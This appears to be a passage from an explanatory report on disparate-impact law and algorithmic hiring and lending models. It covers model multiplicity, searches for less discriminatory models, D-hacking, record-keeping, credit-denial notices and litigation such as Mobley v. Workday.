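| Men passed, of 1,000 | 300 | 285 |
| Women passed, of 1,000 | 230 | 245 |
| Impact ratio | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Correct decisions, of 2,000 | 1,610 (80.5%) | 1,606 (80.3%) |
| People labelled "qualified" among the 530 who pass | 420 | 418 |

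Recruiters would hold 530 interviews with either model. With Model B they would meet two fewer people labelled "qualified", and the impact ratio would rise above four-fifths. Some legal risk would remain, because the 4-point gap would still be 2.03 standard errors, just over the 1.96 threshold that many courts use.

### Why equally accurate models select different people

Computer scientists call it model multiplicity when many models have nearly equal accuracy but decide individual cases differently. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that gets one person in a group of ten wrong. Ten different models could have that 10% error rate, each wrong about a different person. If each model got two people wrong, there would be 45 possibilities, and with 390 mistakes among 2,000 people the number is astronomical. Two models can therefore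 make the same number of mistakes but have different impact ratios, if more of one model's mistakes are rejections of qualified women.

This arithmetic counts patterns of mistakes, most of which no algorithm could produce from its inputs. In practice, different models result from ordinary engineering choices, such as the choice of random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. The seed can determine the order in which the algorithm reads the training cases and, in some kinds of model, the starting values for training. Training with another seed usually produces a slightly different rule that fits the data about as well. Scores shift a little, and some applicants near the cut-off move from one side of it to the other.

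The choice of inputs matters for a similar reason. Test answers and an unbroken work history might predict the label equally well, but a model that relies on work history will pass fewer women who took career breaks. Engineers also choose settings, such as how complex a rule the algorithm may learn and how many times it goes through the training data. Black and colleagues cite an experiment on a criminal risk tool in which some models came within 1% of the original's accuracy but had a racial disparity more than 10% smaller.

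They conclude that a less discriminatory algorithm "almost always" exists, though they do not promise a large improvement. When a model makes few mistakes, other models that are equally accurate can't select very different people. In the hiring example, a model that agreed with every label would pass 400 men and 300 women, for an impact ratio of 0.75, which is worse than Model A's. As accuracy approaches 100%, the gap between the model's selection rates for men and women has to approach the gap in the labels.

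### Whether Models A and B are equivalent

An engineer would first ask whether chance could explain the difference of 0.2 points. With 2,000 test cases, the standard error of Model A's accuracy is about 0.9 points:

√(0.805 × 0.195 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.009

If the engineers had tested the two models on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.25 points. But they tested both on the same people, which allows a tighter comparison. Wherever the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those people have no effect on the difference. Suppose the models disagree about 100 people, and Model A is right about 52 of them and Model B about 48. Then:

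standard error of the difference ≈ √100 ÷ 2,000 = 0.005

The 95% range for Model B therefore runs from 1.2 points less accurate than Model A to 0.8 points more accurate. This range would be narrower if the models disagreed about fewer people. They must disagree about at least 30, since 15 fewer men and 15 more women pass under Model B. If they disagreed about only 30, the standard error of the accuracy difference would be under 0.3 points. The gap between men and women falls by 3 points, with a standard error of about 1 point by the same method, so the evidence that Model B treats women better is stronger than the evidence that it is less accurate.

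Failing to find a difference does not prove that two models are equivalent. To show equivalence, the engineers would choose in advance the largest loss of accuracy that would not matter, and check that the whole range stays within it. If that margin were 1 point, the test on 2,000 people would be inconclusive, because Model B could be 1.2 points worse. With 8,000 people and the same pattern of results, the worst case would be a loss of about 0.7 points, so Model B would pass.

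Statistics cannot determine the margin within which models count as equivalent. Black and colleagues would count them as equivalent if the organisation using them would find them interchangeable in practice. Under that test, an employer that is sued could claim that a difference of 0.2 points in accuracy is vital to its business. Its earlier conduct is a better guide. If it let accuracy fall by a full point between retrainings and did nothing, it can hardly argue that 0.2 points are decisive.

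If the dispute reaches court, a judge will have to decide it without a clear legal standard. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court required an alternative to be "equally effective". Congress rejected that ruling in 1991 by restoring the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the decision, but the Court had not settled the question by then. Some lower courts have continued to require equal effectiveness, while others accept an alternative that is "comparably" effective or of "substantially equal" validity. Black and colleagues prefer the looser reading because Congress had repudiated the stricter one.

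Model B would probably meet the looser standard. Under the stricter one, the employer could cite the four extra mistakes but could not show that they were more than chance. The limits in the Justice Department's 2026 opinion would favour the employer even more.

### The trade-off between accuracy and fairness

Whether a firm must make more mistakes to pass more women depends on the model it starts from, though many engineers expect a trade-off like the one the four extra mistakes seem to show. For every size of gap between men and women there is a lowest achievable error, and engineers call the curve that joins these points the Pareto frontier. A firm whose model lies on the frontier cannot shrink the gap without making more mistakes, but if its model lies off the frontier, another one could have a smaller gap and be at least as accurate.

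Cofone (2025) goes further in a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, and denies that any general trade-off exists. Accuracy means agreement with the outcome the designers chose to predict. If that outcome is biased, a correction can lower measured accuracy and still make a hiring model better at finding good employees.

The case of the 60 capable women whom managers marked down supports his claim. Judged by the managers' labels, Model B makes four fewer correct decisions than Model A. If Model B passed just three more of these women than Model A did, correcting the labels would put it ahead, because each of the three would count as one more correct decision for Model B and one fewer for Model A.

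A team can equalise error rates by making the model worse for the group it had served better, which lowers overall accuracy. For this reason, another of Cofone's arguments is weaker. He observes that some fairness metrics, such as equal true positive rates, are measures of accuracy, and infers that improving them cannot reduce accuracy.

There can also be a real tradeoff when the target is sound, as in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues. Cofone's argument shows that a firm cannot assume such a tradeoff and has to measure it against a target the firm can defend.

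### The argument for a duty to search

Developers who look only at accuracy are unlikely to find a model like B. Black and colleagues therefore argue that employers, lenders and landlords should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models before they use one with a disparate impact. Firms compare candidate models anyway. If a rejected applicant had to find the alternative instead, her success would depend mostly on her resources.

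Black and colleagues propose that a firm being sued should have to show, as part of proving business necessity, that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives. They also propose that regulators require a search while the firm is developing the model. What counts as reasonable would depend on the cost of each step, industry practice and the severity of the disparity, and the firm would have to record why it stopped searching. The proposal covers only algorithms, because they are easy to compare numerically, but Black and colleagues accept that a method without an algorithm would often reduce the disparity most.

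Under the usual three-step test, the plaintiff has the burden of proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development kept that burden on the plaintiff in its 2013 regulation, reasoning that neither side should have to prove a negative. Black and colleagues reply that a firm would have to prove only that it searched for one, which is easier than proving that nothing better exists.

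They also find some support in older cases. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court held that an employer could claim business necessity only if no acceptable alternative would do the job equally well with less racial impact. Four years later, *Albemarle* treated the alternative as something for the plaintiff to show, but did not reject *Lorillard*. Even after Congress wrote the plaintiff's burden into the statute, some courts asked employers about alternatives. *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993) concerned a ban on beards for delivery drivers, which excluded many black men with a skin condition that makes shaving difficult. The appeals court required the company to prove that no effective alternative existed, and the company failed because it could easily have made a medical exception.

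These cases make the duty a plausible extension of the law, but no court had adopted it when Black and colleagues wrote. Their argument also relies on the Uniform Guidelines, under which employers validating a test should make "a reasonable effort" to learn of alternatives. The EEOC is now trying to withdraw those guidelines. The argument is less needed in Europe, where employers already have to show that no less harmful means would meet their need.

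Lenders' advisers complain that a search for less discriminatory alternatives could go on forever, but the cases suggest that firms must bear some expense, though not an unlimited amount. *Lorillard* held that avoiding the expense of changing a practice does not justify the practice, and the EEOC reasoned in 1971 that an employer should bear more expense when the impact is larger. Other courts have rejected alternatives as too expensive, especially when it was unclear that they would reduce the disparity. Training another version of a small model costs almost nothing, but collecting better labels can be expensive, so objections about cost are stronger against collecting labels.

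**Claims by men.** An employer that prefers Model B because it passes more women has taken sex into account. At least 15 men in the test group pass under Model A but fail under Model B, and a man later rejected by Model B could cite the employer's reason for choosing it. Black and colleagues argue that their search uses group data only to test finished models, which should not amount to disparate treatment. *Ricci* suggests that this argument is strongest if the employer chooses between comparable models before real applicants apply.

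If employers have no duty to search for less discriminatory models, an employer may be legally safer if it never searches. Title VII makes an employer liable if it "refuses to adopt" a less discriminatory alternative. An employer that finds such a model but keeps its existing one has created evidence of a refusal, while one that never searched can say that nobody offered it an alternative.

### Search methods and their limits

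The simplest search is to retrain the same model with different seeds and, among the versions that are accurate enough, keep the one with the smallest gap. This takes little effort, but it explores only one design. Black and colleagues compare model development to a tree, in which each early decision, such as which inputs to use, commits the team to one branch and leaves the rest unexplored. In a fuller search, the team revisits those decisions and tries other target definitions, data and inputs.

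*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi et al., 2025) distinguishes a "vertical" search, which tunes one kind of model, from a "horizontal" search, which compares different kinds. For example, a lender might compare logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, with a random forest, which combines many branching sets of yes-or-no questions. The paper recommends the horizontal search as a minimum for organisations with few resources, either before tuning or instead of it. Without tuning, a horizontal search can reject a kind of model without finding its better versions.

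For some simple models, an optimisation program can find the least discriminatory version exactly. The general problem is NP-hard, however, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Even an exact solution may be the least discriminatory only on the data used to find it.

Samad and colleagues also review methods that change the training data, the training process or the finished scores. Changing the data works with any model but can distort the data. Changing the training process can balance fairness and accuracy better but requires access to that process. Adjusting the scores avoids retraining but cannot add information that the scores lack. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which employs several of the paper's authors, reports that one method of changing the training process reduced racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% without loss of accuracy. Methods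 that use race or sex in training carry the same legal risks as any fairness penalty.

A search can also reduce disparity for one group while increasing it for another, and an engineer who optimises a single ratio will not notice. Black and colleagues warn that a model may narrow the gap between white and black borrowers but widen the gap between white and Hispanic borrowers, or between men and women.

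It also matters which disparity is measured. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, criticise regulators for looking only at approval rates and loan terms, and want them to consider differences in predictive accuracy as well. Credit scores predict default less well for minority applicants, so a lender could approve equal shares of two groups and still turn away more creditworthy people in one of them.

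Model B could pose this problem. Suppose it passes 285 men and 245 women, of whom 230 men and 188 women are labelled "qualified". It then passes 57.5% of qualified men and 62.7% of qualified women, whereas Model A passed 60% of each. A team that had promised equal true positive rates would have to explain why it chose a better impact ratio instead.

### D-hacking

Searching through many models creates a statistical trap. Suppose ten models all have a true gap of 4 points, and the engineers test each one on a different sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The standard error of each measured gap is about 2 points, and the lowest of ten such measurements falls on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value:

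4 − 1.54 × 2 ≈ 0.9

The selected model appears to have almost no gap, although it is no better than the other nine. Testing all ten models on the same people reduces this effect but does not remove it.

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall named the problem after p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. It can be deliberate or accidental. They trained four kinds of model on Boston mortgage records, using software designed to equalise approval rates for men and women. They did this ten times, each time randomly splitting the records into training and test data.

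| Kind of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on one chosen division |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |

Logistic regression had by far the largest average gap, but a lender that reported results only for the chosen division of the data could present it as the fairest of the four models. Its accuracy on that division was about 93%, so the result would not otherwise look suspicious. It is therefore risky to base a horizontal search on a single test set.

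The gap can also grow when the population changes. In another experiment, Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested models on Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points, even though its accuracy improved. A random forest looked best in Suffolk County, with a gap of 1.0 point, but in the rural area its gap rose to 5.9 points and the support vector machine did better.

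The two causes need different checks. Engineers can guard against chance by averaging the gap over many splits of the data and then testing the chosen model once on people whose records were not used to choose it. They can guard against a change of population only with data from the places and periods in which they will use the model. Black, Gillis and Hall also want developers to register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis, including those with unwelcome results. They would require a firm that claims to have removed a disparity to show, as a plaintiff must, that its result is not just chance.

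If the engineers found Model B by searching 50 discarded versions for the smallest gap, its 3-point improvement is probably overstated, and the standard error of 1 point does not account for the search. The hiring team needs a new test before relying on the improvement.

### When a search has gone far enough

One critic of the duty complained in 2022 that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) propose a limit for one part of the search, repeated retraining. Under their proposal, the firm keeps training models until it can show that another one is unlikely to help much.

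1. The firm fixes a random training procedure and an accuracy threshold. Only models that meet the threshold count.
2. It divides the cost of training one more model by the value it places on reducing the gap by one unit. The result, γ, is the smallest expected improvement that would justify another model.
3. It chooses δ, the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails, such as 5%.
4. It trains a model, measures the gap on test data and keeps the model with the smallest gap so far.
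5. It calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat this one.
6. It multiplies that chance by the largest possible improvement. Without further assumptions, this is the whole remaining gap, since the next model might have none.
7. It stops when the product falls below γ. Otherwise it returns to step 4.

After t models, where t is at least 2, the upper limit in step 5 is:

1 − ((t − 1) ÷ δ + 1)^(−1 ÷ (t − 1))

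Suppose the smallest gap found in the hiring example remains 4 points and δ is 5%. After 10 models, the upper limit on the chance that another model narrows the gap is 44%, so the expected improvement from training one more could be as much as 1.8 points. If the employer thinks another model is worth training only for an expected improvement of at least half a point, it can stop after 54 models. If a tenth of a point is enough, it has to train 351.

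The formula accounts for the firm checking its results after every model and deciding whether to continue, whereas an ordinary confidence interval assumes that the firm fixed the number of models beforehand. Because the test data are limited, a model's low measured gap is partly due to luck. For the guarantee to hold, Hays and colleagues also assume that the part due to luck does not shrink as the search finds lower gaps.

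They tested the rule on three public data sets about income, employment and mortgages, using three common kinds of model. Among models trained in the same way, the gap between groups often varied by about 20 points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, the expected gain from training another was hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases fewer than 10 models were enough. The rule is conservative, so training generally continued for tens of models after the true gain had become too small to matter. Narrowing the gap usually involved little loss of accuracy. The main exception was random forests trained on mortgage data, where the model with the smallest gap could be about 5 points less accurate.

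Training cost about $0.00004 per model, which weakens the cost objection for models of this size. But each training sample came from only 3,000 records. Lenders often use hundreds of thousands or millions of records, which makes each model more expensive to train and probably makes the models more alike. Hays and colleagues therefore do not expect the same figures in industry.

The rule also lets the firm decide how much a smaller gap is worth. A firm that cares little about disparity can set γ high and stop early with a valid guarantee, though a court could still use the record to ask whether that value was reasonable. The guarantee also covers only the procedure that the firm fixed at the start. If the firm retrained a thousand times on managers' biased labels, it would learn only that more retraining on the same labels is pointless.

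### What a claimant can show with limited access

If the employer has not searched for a less discriminatory model, the rejected woman has to prove that one exists. Courts reject speculative alternatives, and the employer is likely to claim that its model and data are trade secrets. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for her to estimate whether a better model exists without building one of the same size.

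She would need test data, a small sample of the training data, the size of the employer's model and the number of cases used to train it. She would train several small models, each with a different penalty for group differences, and plot their prediction error against the gap between groups. Fitting a formula to the lowest points would give her the Pareto frontier for small models. Errors fall fairly predictably as models and data sets grow, so she can use the formula to estimate the frontier for a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's model has a much wider gap than the estimated frontier at the same error, a less discriminatory model should exist. The formula has seven unknown constants, so seven small models could be enough, though more would give a better estimate.

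In tests on artificial data, the formula matched the results well but not perfectly, and several sets of constants fitted the same points. Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because real searches rarely find the best possible models and so understate how far the employer's model is from the frontier. But Cen and colleagues also suggest choosing a curve that lies entirely below the measured points. An employer's expert would certainly object that this moves the estimated frontier away from the employer's model and could exaggerate the distance.

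The theory also raises legal difficulties. It measures the difference in average scores, while her claim concerns who passes the cut-off. It allows the model to use each person's group as an input, which an employer could not lawfully do. And a point on a curve is not a practice that the employer has refused to adopt. Cen and colleagues do not know whether courts would accept such evidence as proof, but suggest that it could at least support a request for access to the model and its data, which seems the more realistic use for now.

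Lenders' data pose another problem for a claimant, because they don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) assume that the current model's decision was right wherever an outcome is missing. They then ask whether an alternative could still make fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in approval rates. If it could, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were.

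Suppose the current model rejects all 100 past applicants in a certain category. Before the model was introduced, loan officers approved 70 of them, and 60 repaid. The test counts the 30 they refused as defaults, which is the assumption most favourable to the model. Even then, approving all 100 would be right for 60 and wrong for 40, so the model makes too many mistakes in this category. If the officers had approved only 50, of whom 45 repaid, the test would count 55 defaults and could not show that the model makes too many mistakes, although the true number of defaults might be as low as 5.

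A negative result therefore does not show that no better model exists. The test also requires that applicants of every kind include some who repaid and some who defaulted, so it cannot be used where the lender has always refused a certain kind of applicant. When the test finds a better model, it supplies the rule, which does not use an applicant's group as an input. The rule is sure to be more accurate for both groups, but its gap might be no smaller. The claimant could then give up some of the extra accuracy to reduce the gap.

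Liu and colleagues also describe a version that gives more definite answers by assuming that, among people with the same recorded details, those the lender refused would have repaid at the same rate as those it approved. This assumption is doubtful if loan officers acted on things they did not write down, such as how an applicant was dressed. In their October 2026 draft, they do not apply the method to real data, and the software is still under development.

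## Records, explanations and proof in a dispute

A claimant who gets access to an employer's model still has to connect it to her own rejection. In an American lawsuit she does this mainly through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Her lawyers can ask for code, test results and messages between engineers. An expert then analyses the material, and the judge can exclude the expert's opinion if the data or the method is unreliable.

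Engineers produce most of this material for their own purposes, but a court may use it for others. For example, a log of fifty discarded versions of the hiring model helped the team choose which one to use, and the rejected woman's lawyers may use the same log to identify less discriminatory alternatives.

### What engineers record and what a court needs

A model card is a short document in which developers describe a model's purpose, training data and performance. An experiment log records the settings and results of each training run. Both describe a model in general, but a court has to establish what happened to particular people on particular dates.

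Suppose the employer's screen scored a woman 0.58 on 3 March and rejected her. The model card gives a cut-off of 0.55, which she would have passed. But a recruiter had raised the cut-off to 0.60 on 1 March because the interview schedule was full, and nobody updated the card. The engineers have since retrained the model, and the new version gives her file 0.63. Anyone who relied on the card or the current model would conclude that she had passed.

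| What a court may need | What the card or log usually contains | What the employer should also keep |
|---|---|---|
| The version in use on 3 March | The version the team tested | A copy of each version, with the dates of its use |
| Its inputs | A list of the kinds of input | The values the model received for her, including any misreading of her résumé |
| The cut-off | The cut-off used in testing | Each change, its date and who approved it |
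| The people affected | Results for a test set | Scores and outcomes for everyone who applied |
| The alternatives rejected | The accuracy of other versions | Their selection rates by group |
| The reasons | Often nothing | Notes from the time on why the team chose this model and this cut-off |

Under EEOC rules, private employers must generally keep hiring records for one year, and once somebody files a charge they must keep the relevant records until the case ends. Lenders must keep most application records for 25 months under Regulation B. These rules date from when applications were on paper, so it is less clear whether they cover an old version of a model. California's employment regulations are more explicit, and since October 2025 they have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including data used to develop or customise a system for a particular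 employer.

A company that expects a lawsuit also has to stop deleting relevant files. If it loses electronic records it should have kept, a federal judge can order it to make up for the harm to the other side. If it destroyed the records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the company.

### Fifteen enforcement actions

Chien and colleagues studied 15 US enforcement actions to find out where investigators of algorithms get stuck. They searched the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis for documents that mentioned algorithms at least three times, along with discrimination or bias and some form of enforcement. The search, current to 16 May 2025, returned 88 results, including duplicates. They discarded cases in which "discriminate" meant "distinguish" or the algorithm was incidental. Because the databases miss many trial-court and agency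 records, they also searched Google, government websites and a third legal database.

The 15 actions include private lawsuits, regulators' investigations and complaints to regulators, in fields from insurance to parole. At least six had ended in settlements. Chien and colleagues identified five gaps in the research that investigators could draw on:

1. *Finding an equally accurate, less discriminatory model.* The insurer Allstate agreed to adopt a new pricing algorithm when it settled a race discrimination case, but the settlement papers do not describe how anyone developed it.
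2. *Cascading bias.* One biased score can feed another, as the plaintiffs alleged of the credit scores behind SafeRent's tenant scores.
3. *Quantifying disparate impact.* Investigators need to measure systems that change over time, and losses that continue after the decision, such as the wealth a family never builds because a lender refused it a mortgage.
4. *Information barriers.* Companies hand over incomplete records, sometimes because they documented little and sometimes on purpose.
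5. *Missing data on protected groups.* Allstate did not record its customers' race, so it could not notify the people whom the lawsuit might cover. Estimates of race only partly fill this gap.

For the fourth gap, Chien and colleagues want methods for reconstructing old versions of a model from fragments of code and deployment logs. These would help investigators, but it would be far cheaper for companies to keep the old versions. Public reporting also helps. Mortgage applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 could cite research based on data that mortgage lenders must disclose by law.

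Chien and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is incomplete, since agencies and state courts keep separate records and often do not put them online. A search for "algorithm" can also miss a complaint about "software" or a "score", and no search finds people who never learned that a model had rejected them. The sample is therefore good evidence of the kinds of problem that arise, but not of how common they are or how often claimants win. Not every case needs new research. For example, the EEOC alleged that recruiting software at the tutoring company iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60, a rule that anyone with access to the settings could read.

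### The Apple Card inquiry

In one of the 15 actions, the investigators had plenty of data. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him far more credit than it offered his wife. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, replied that he had received ten times his wife's limit, although they had no separate accounts or assets. Goldman Sachs issued the card and made the credit decisions. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) 16 months later.

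According to PaymentsJournal, the regulator reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and applicants, and analysed data on about 400,000 applications from New York. *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* explains that the regulator looked for both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Its regression analysis found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had comparable outcomes. The regulator also reviewed the files of people who had complained. Chien and colleagues report that the bank could identify the factors behind each of these decisions, such as income, debts or missed payments. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination.

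Both methods were needed. A regression on 400,000 applications cannot show why one woman received a low limit, and a review of individual files can miss a bank treating women more harshly on average. The bank could give a plausible reason in every file but overlook the same faults in men.

Many of the complaints came from spouses who shared their finances. *New York Department of Financial Services Finds Goldman Sachs Did Not Violate* quotes the regulator as saying that these spouses believed a shared credit card entitled them to the same offer, even if one of them was only an authorised user. An authorised user can spend on a card without owing the debt, so a lender learns less from the card about whether that person repays.

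The regression does not show whether credit histories themselves put women at a disadvantage, for instance because couples had opened accounts in the husband's name. If they did, a lender facing a disparate-impact claim would have to justify using them. Even so, the regulator's finding was broader than "no evidence of deliberate discrimination", as Chien and colleagues' table records it, because the regulator had also tested for unequal results.

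Banking Dive reports that the regulator did criticise the companies for poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, which had undermined trust in the decisions. During the inquiry, the companies changed a policy that had made approved applicants wait six months before appealing their credit terms.

### Notices of credit denial

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must normally notify her within 30 days and either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually used, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.

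The April 2026 rule that removed the effects test left these duties in place. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB applied them to complex algorithms and warned that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by saying its model is too opaque. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on any circular, but a lender should check a circular's status before citing it. Circulars are easier to withdraw than regulations, and the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025.

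Engineers usually explain a single decision with feature-attribution scores, which divide the difference between an applicant's score and a baseline score among the model's inputs. Suppose a lender uses a simple model that adds up the effects of its inputs, with a cut-off score of 0.60.

| | Score or effect |
|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0.70 |
| Behaviour segment 14 | −0.10 |
| Missed payments | −0.05 |
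| Income | −0.03 |
| This applicant | 0.52 |

Segment 14 is the most influential input. A separate algorithm created it by grouping customers with similar account records, and nobody gave the group a meaning. A notice that cited "segment 14" would describe the calculation accurately, but the applicant could not understand it or argue that she belonged in a different segment.

Suppose the engineers investigate and find that she is in segment 14 because the bank's records list three home addresses for her in one year. She can understand that reason, and she can contest it because two of the addresses are misspellings of the third. If correcting them removed the segment's whole effect, her score would rise to 0.62 and she would get the loan.

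Attribution scores also depend on the baseline. Suppose another lender's scorecard gives an applicant 10 points for the length of her credit history and 12 for her level of debt. The average applicant gets 25 and 20, so her biggest shortfall is in credit history, at 15 points. Applicants who barely passed get 14 and 19 on average, and compared with them her biggest shortfall is in debt, at 7 points. The commentary to Regulation B allows either comparison, so a lawful notice could list either reason first.

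A lender's stated reason can be accurate without being a good reason. In the commentary's example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against her, but it would have to justify using the factor if it had a disparate impact and the law allowed a claim.

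Job applicants and tenants have no general federal right to be told why they were rejected. If a landlord refuses someone because of a report from a screening company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the landlord to name the company and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. An employer must give a job applicant a copy of such a report before rejecting her because of it.

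### The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling

European law requires a more intelligible explanation. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A woman known in the case as CK asked for this information after an Austrian mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract. The company had relied on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

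In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that such a person can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result. In the lending example, the bank could tell the applicant that she would have passed with one address on file. That is far more useful to her than an attribution of −0.10 to segment 14. But such a statement can also be true and still not help, for example if a bank tells a low-paid applicant that she would have passed with twice the income.

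Dun & Bradstreet argued that the details were trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court treated a credit agency's score as a decision in itself where the lender draws strongly on it, so a lender cannot always avoid the right by having a person sign the final decision. A claimant can use an explanation to identify which practice to challenge, but the explanation does not prove discrimination.

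### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruiting software. All of them rejected him. In one case he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in federal court in California.

Workday replied that it only sells software. Law and the Workplace (2024) reports that the court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday was an "employment agency". He amended it to argue that Workday was the employers' agent. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include an agent. Judge Rita Lin accepted the argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting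 in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that if employers delegate rejecting applicants to an agent, it makes no difference whether the agent uses people or software.

The judge tested Workday's position by imagining a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically black colleges. The employers would not know, so they would not be liable for intentional discrimination, and without agent liability nobody would be. A vendor whose software only applies an employer's own criteria, as a spreadsheet does, would not be an agent. Labor and Employment Law Insights notes that she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving the disparate impact claims. At this stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

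The age claim then became a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Judge Lin defined this phrase to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that Workday either passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

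One of the tools compares an applicant's skills with the job advertisement and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The judge did not decide whether a rating below "strong" counts as a denial. The answer could change the measured disparity, as moving a cut-off does. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, but she did not accept that the number of possible victims justified withholding notice from them. In July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025), she also refused to exclude applicants screened by HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024.

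In March 2026 the judge rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination act lets employees, but not job applicants, claim disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts covering other states have accepted that argument, so it is not as weak as Bussing suggests in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July the judge refused to let Workday appeal on the point before the case ends. The age claim could still fail on a later appeal.

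In June, the judge allowed the claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs alleged Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. The judge held that a vendor is directly liable under state law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. Applicants who live outside California may therefore be able to sue a Californian vendor under California law.

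The plaintiffs have since asked to bring class claims too, and Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that a hearing is set for March 2027. By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes two filings of 10 November, in which Workday opposed the classes and asked the judge to break up the collective. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the collective's members. It also says the plaintiffs' witnesses describe the same rejections and lack of response from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

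If that is right, the software cannot have caused the rejections by the second group. It may still have caused some of the rejections by the first, and testing that requires comparing the scores and selection rates of older and younger applicants. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery did not include it, and offered no opinion on causation. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

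### Who holds the applicants' data

In 2025 Judge Lin expected Workday to be able to retrieve the applicants' data, because its customer contracts allowed disclosure under a court order. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles discovery in the case, refused to make Workday produce it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a party must produce only what it controls, and Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. CDF Labor Law (2026) points to the contract, under which the customer owns its content.

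Some subpoenaed employers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. An employer buying a screening tool should therefore settle in the contract who stores each applicant's score and inputs, for how long, and who will produce them, since it may need those records for its own defence. Magistrate Judge Beeler ordered Workday to hand over its reports to federal agencies on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools in its hiring.

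### Privilege and candid test results

The plaintiffs also wanted Workday's tests for bias. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the facts behind them. The plaintiffs argued that code and test data are technical work, which does not become privileged just because a lawyer asked for it.

Magistrate Judge Beeler sided with Workday. In *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, explains her reasons. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests, the purpose of the tests was legal advice, and Workday had not given the results to any regulator. Raw applicant data would not be privileged, but a lawyer's choice of what to compile and compare can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Judge Lin upheld the order on 24 June 2026.

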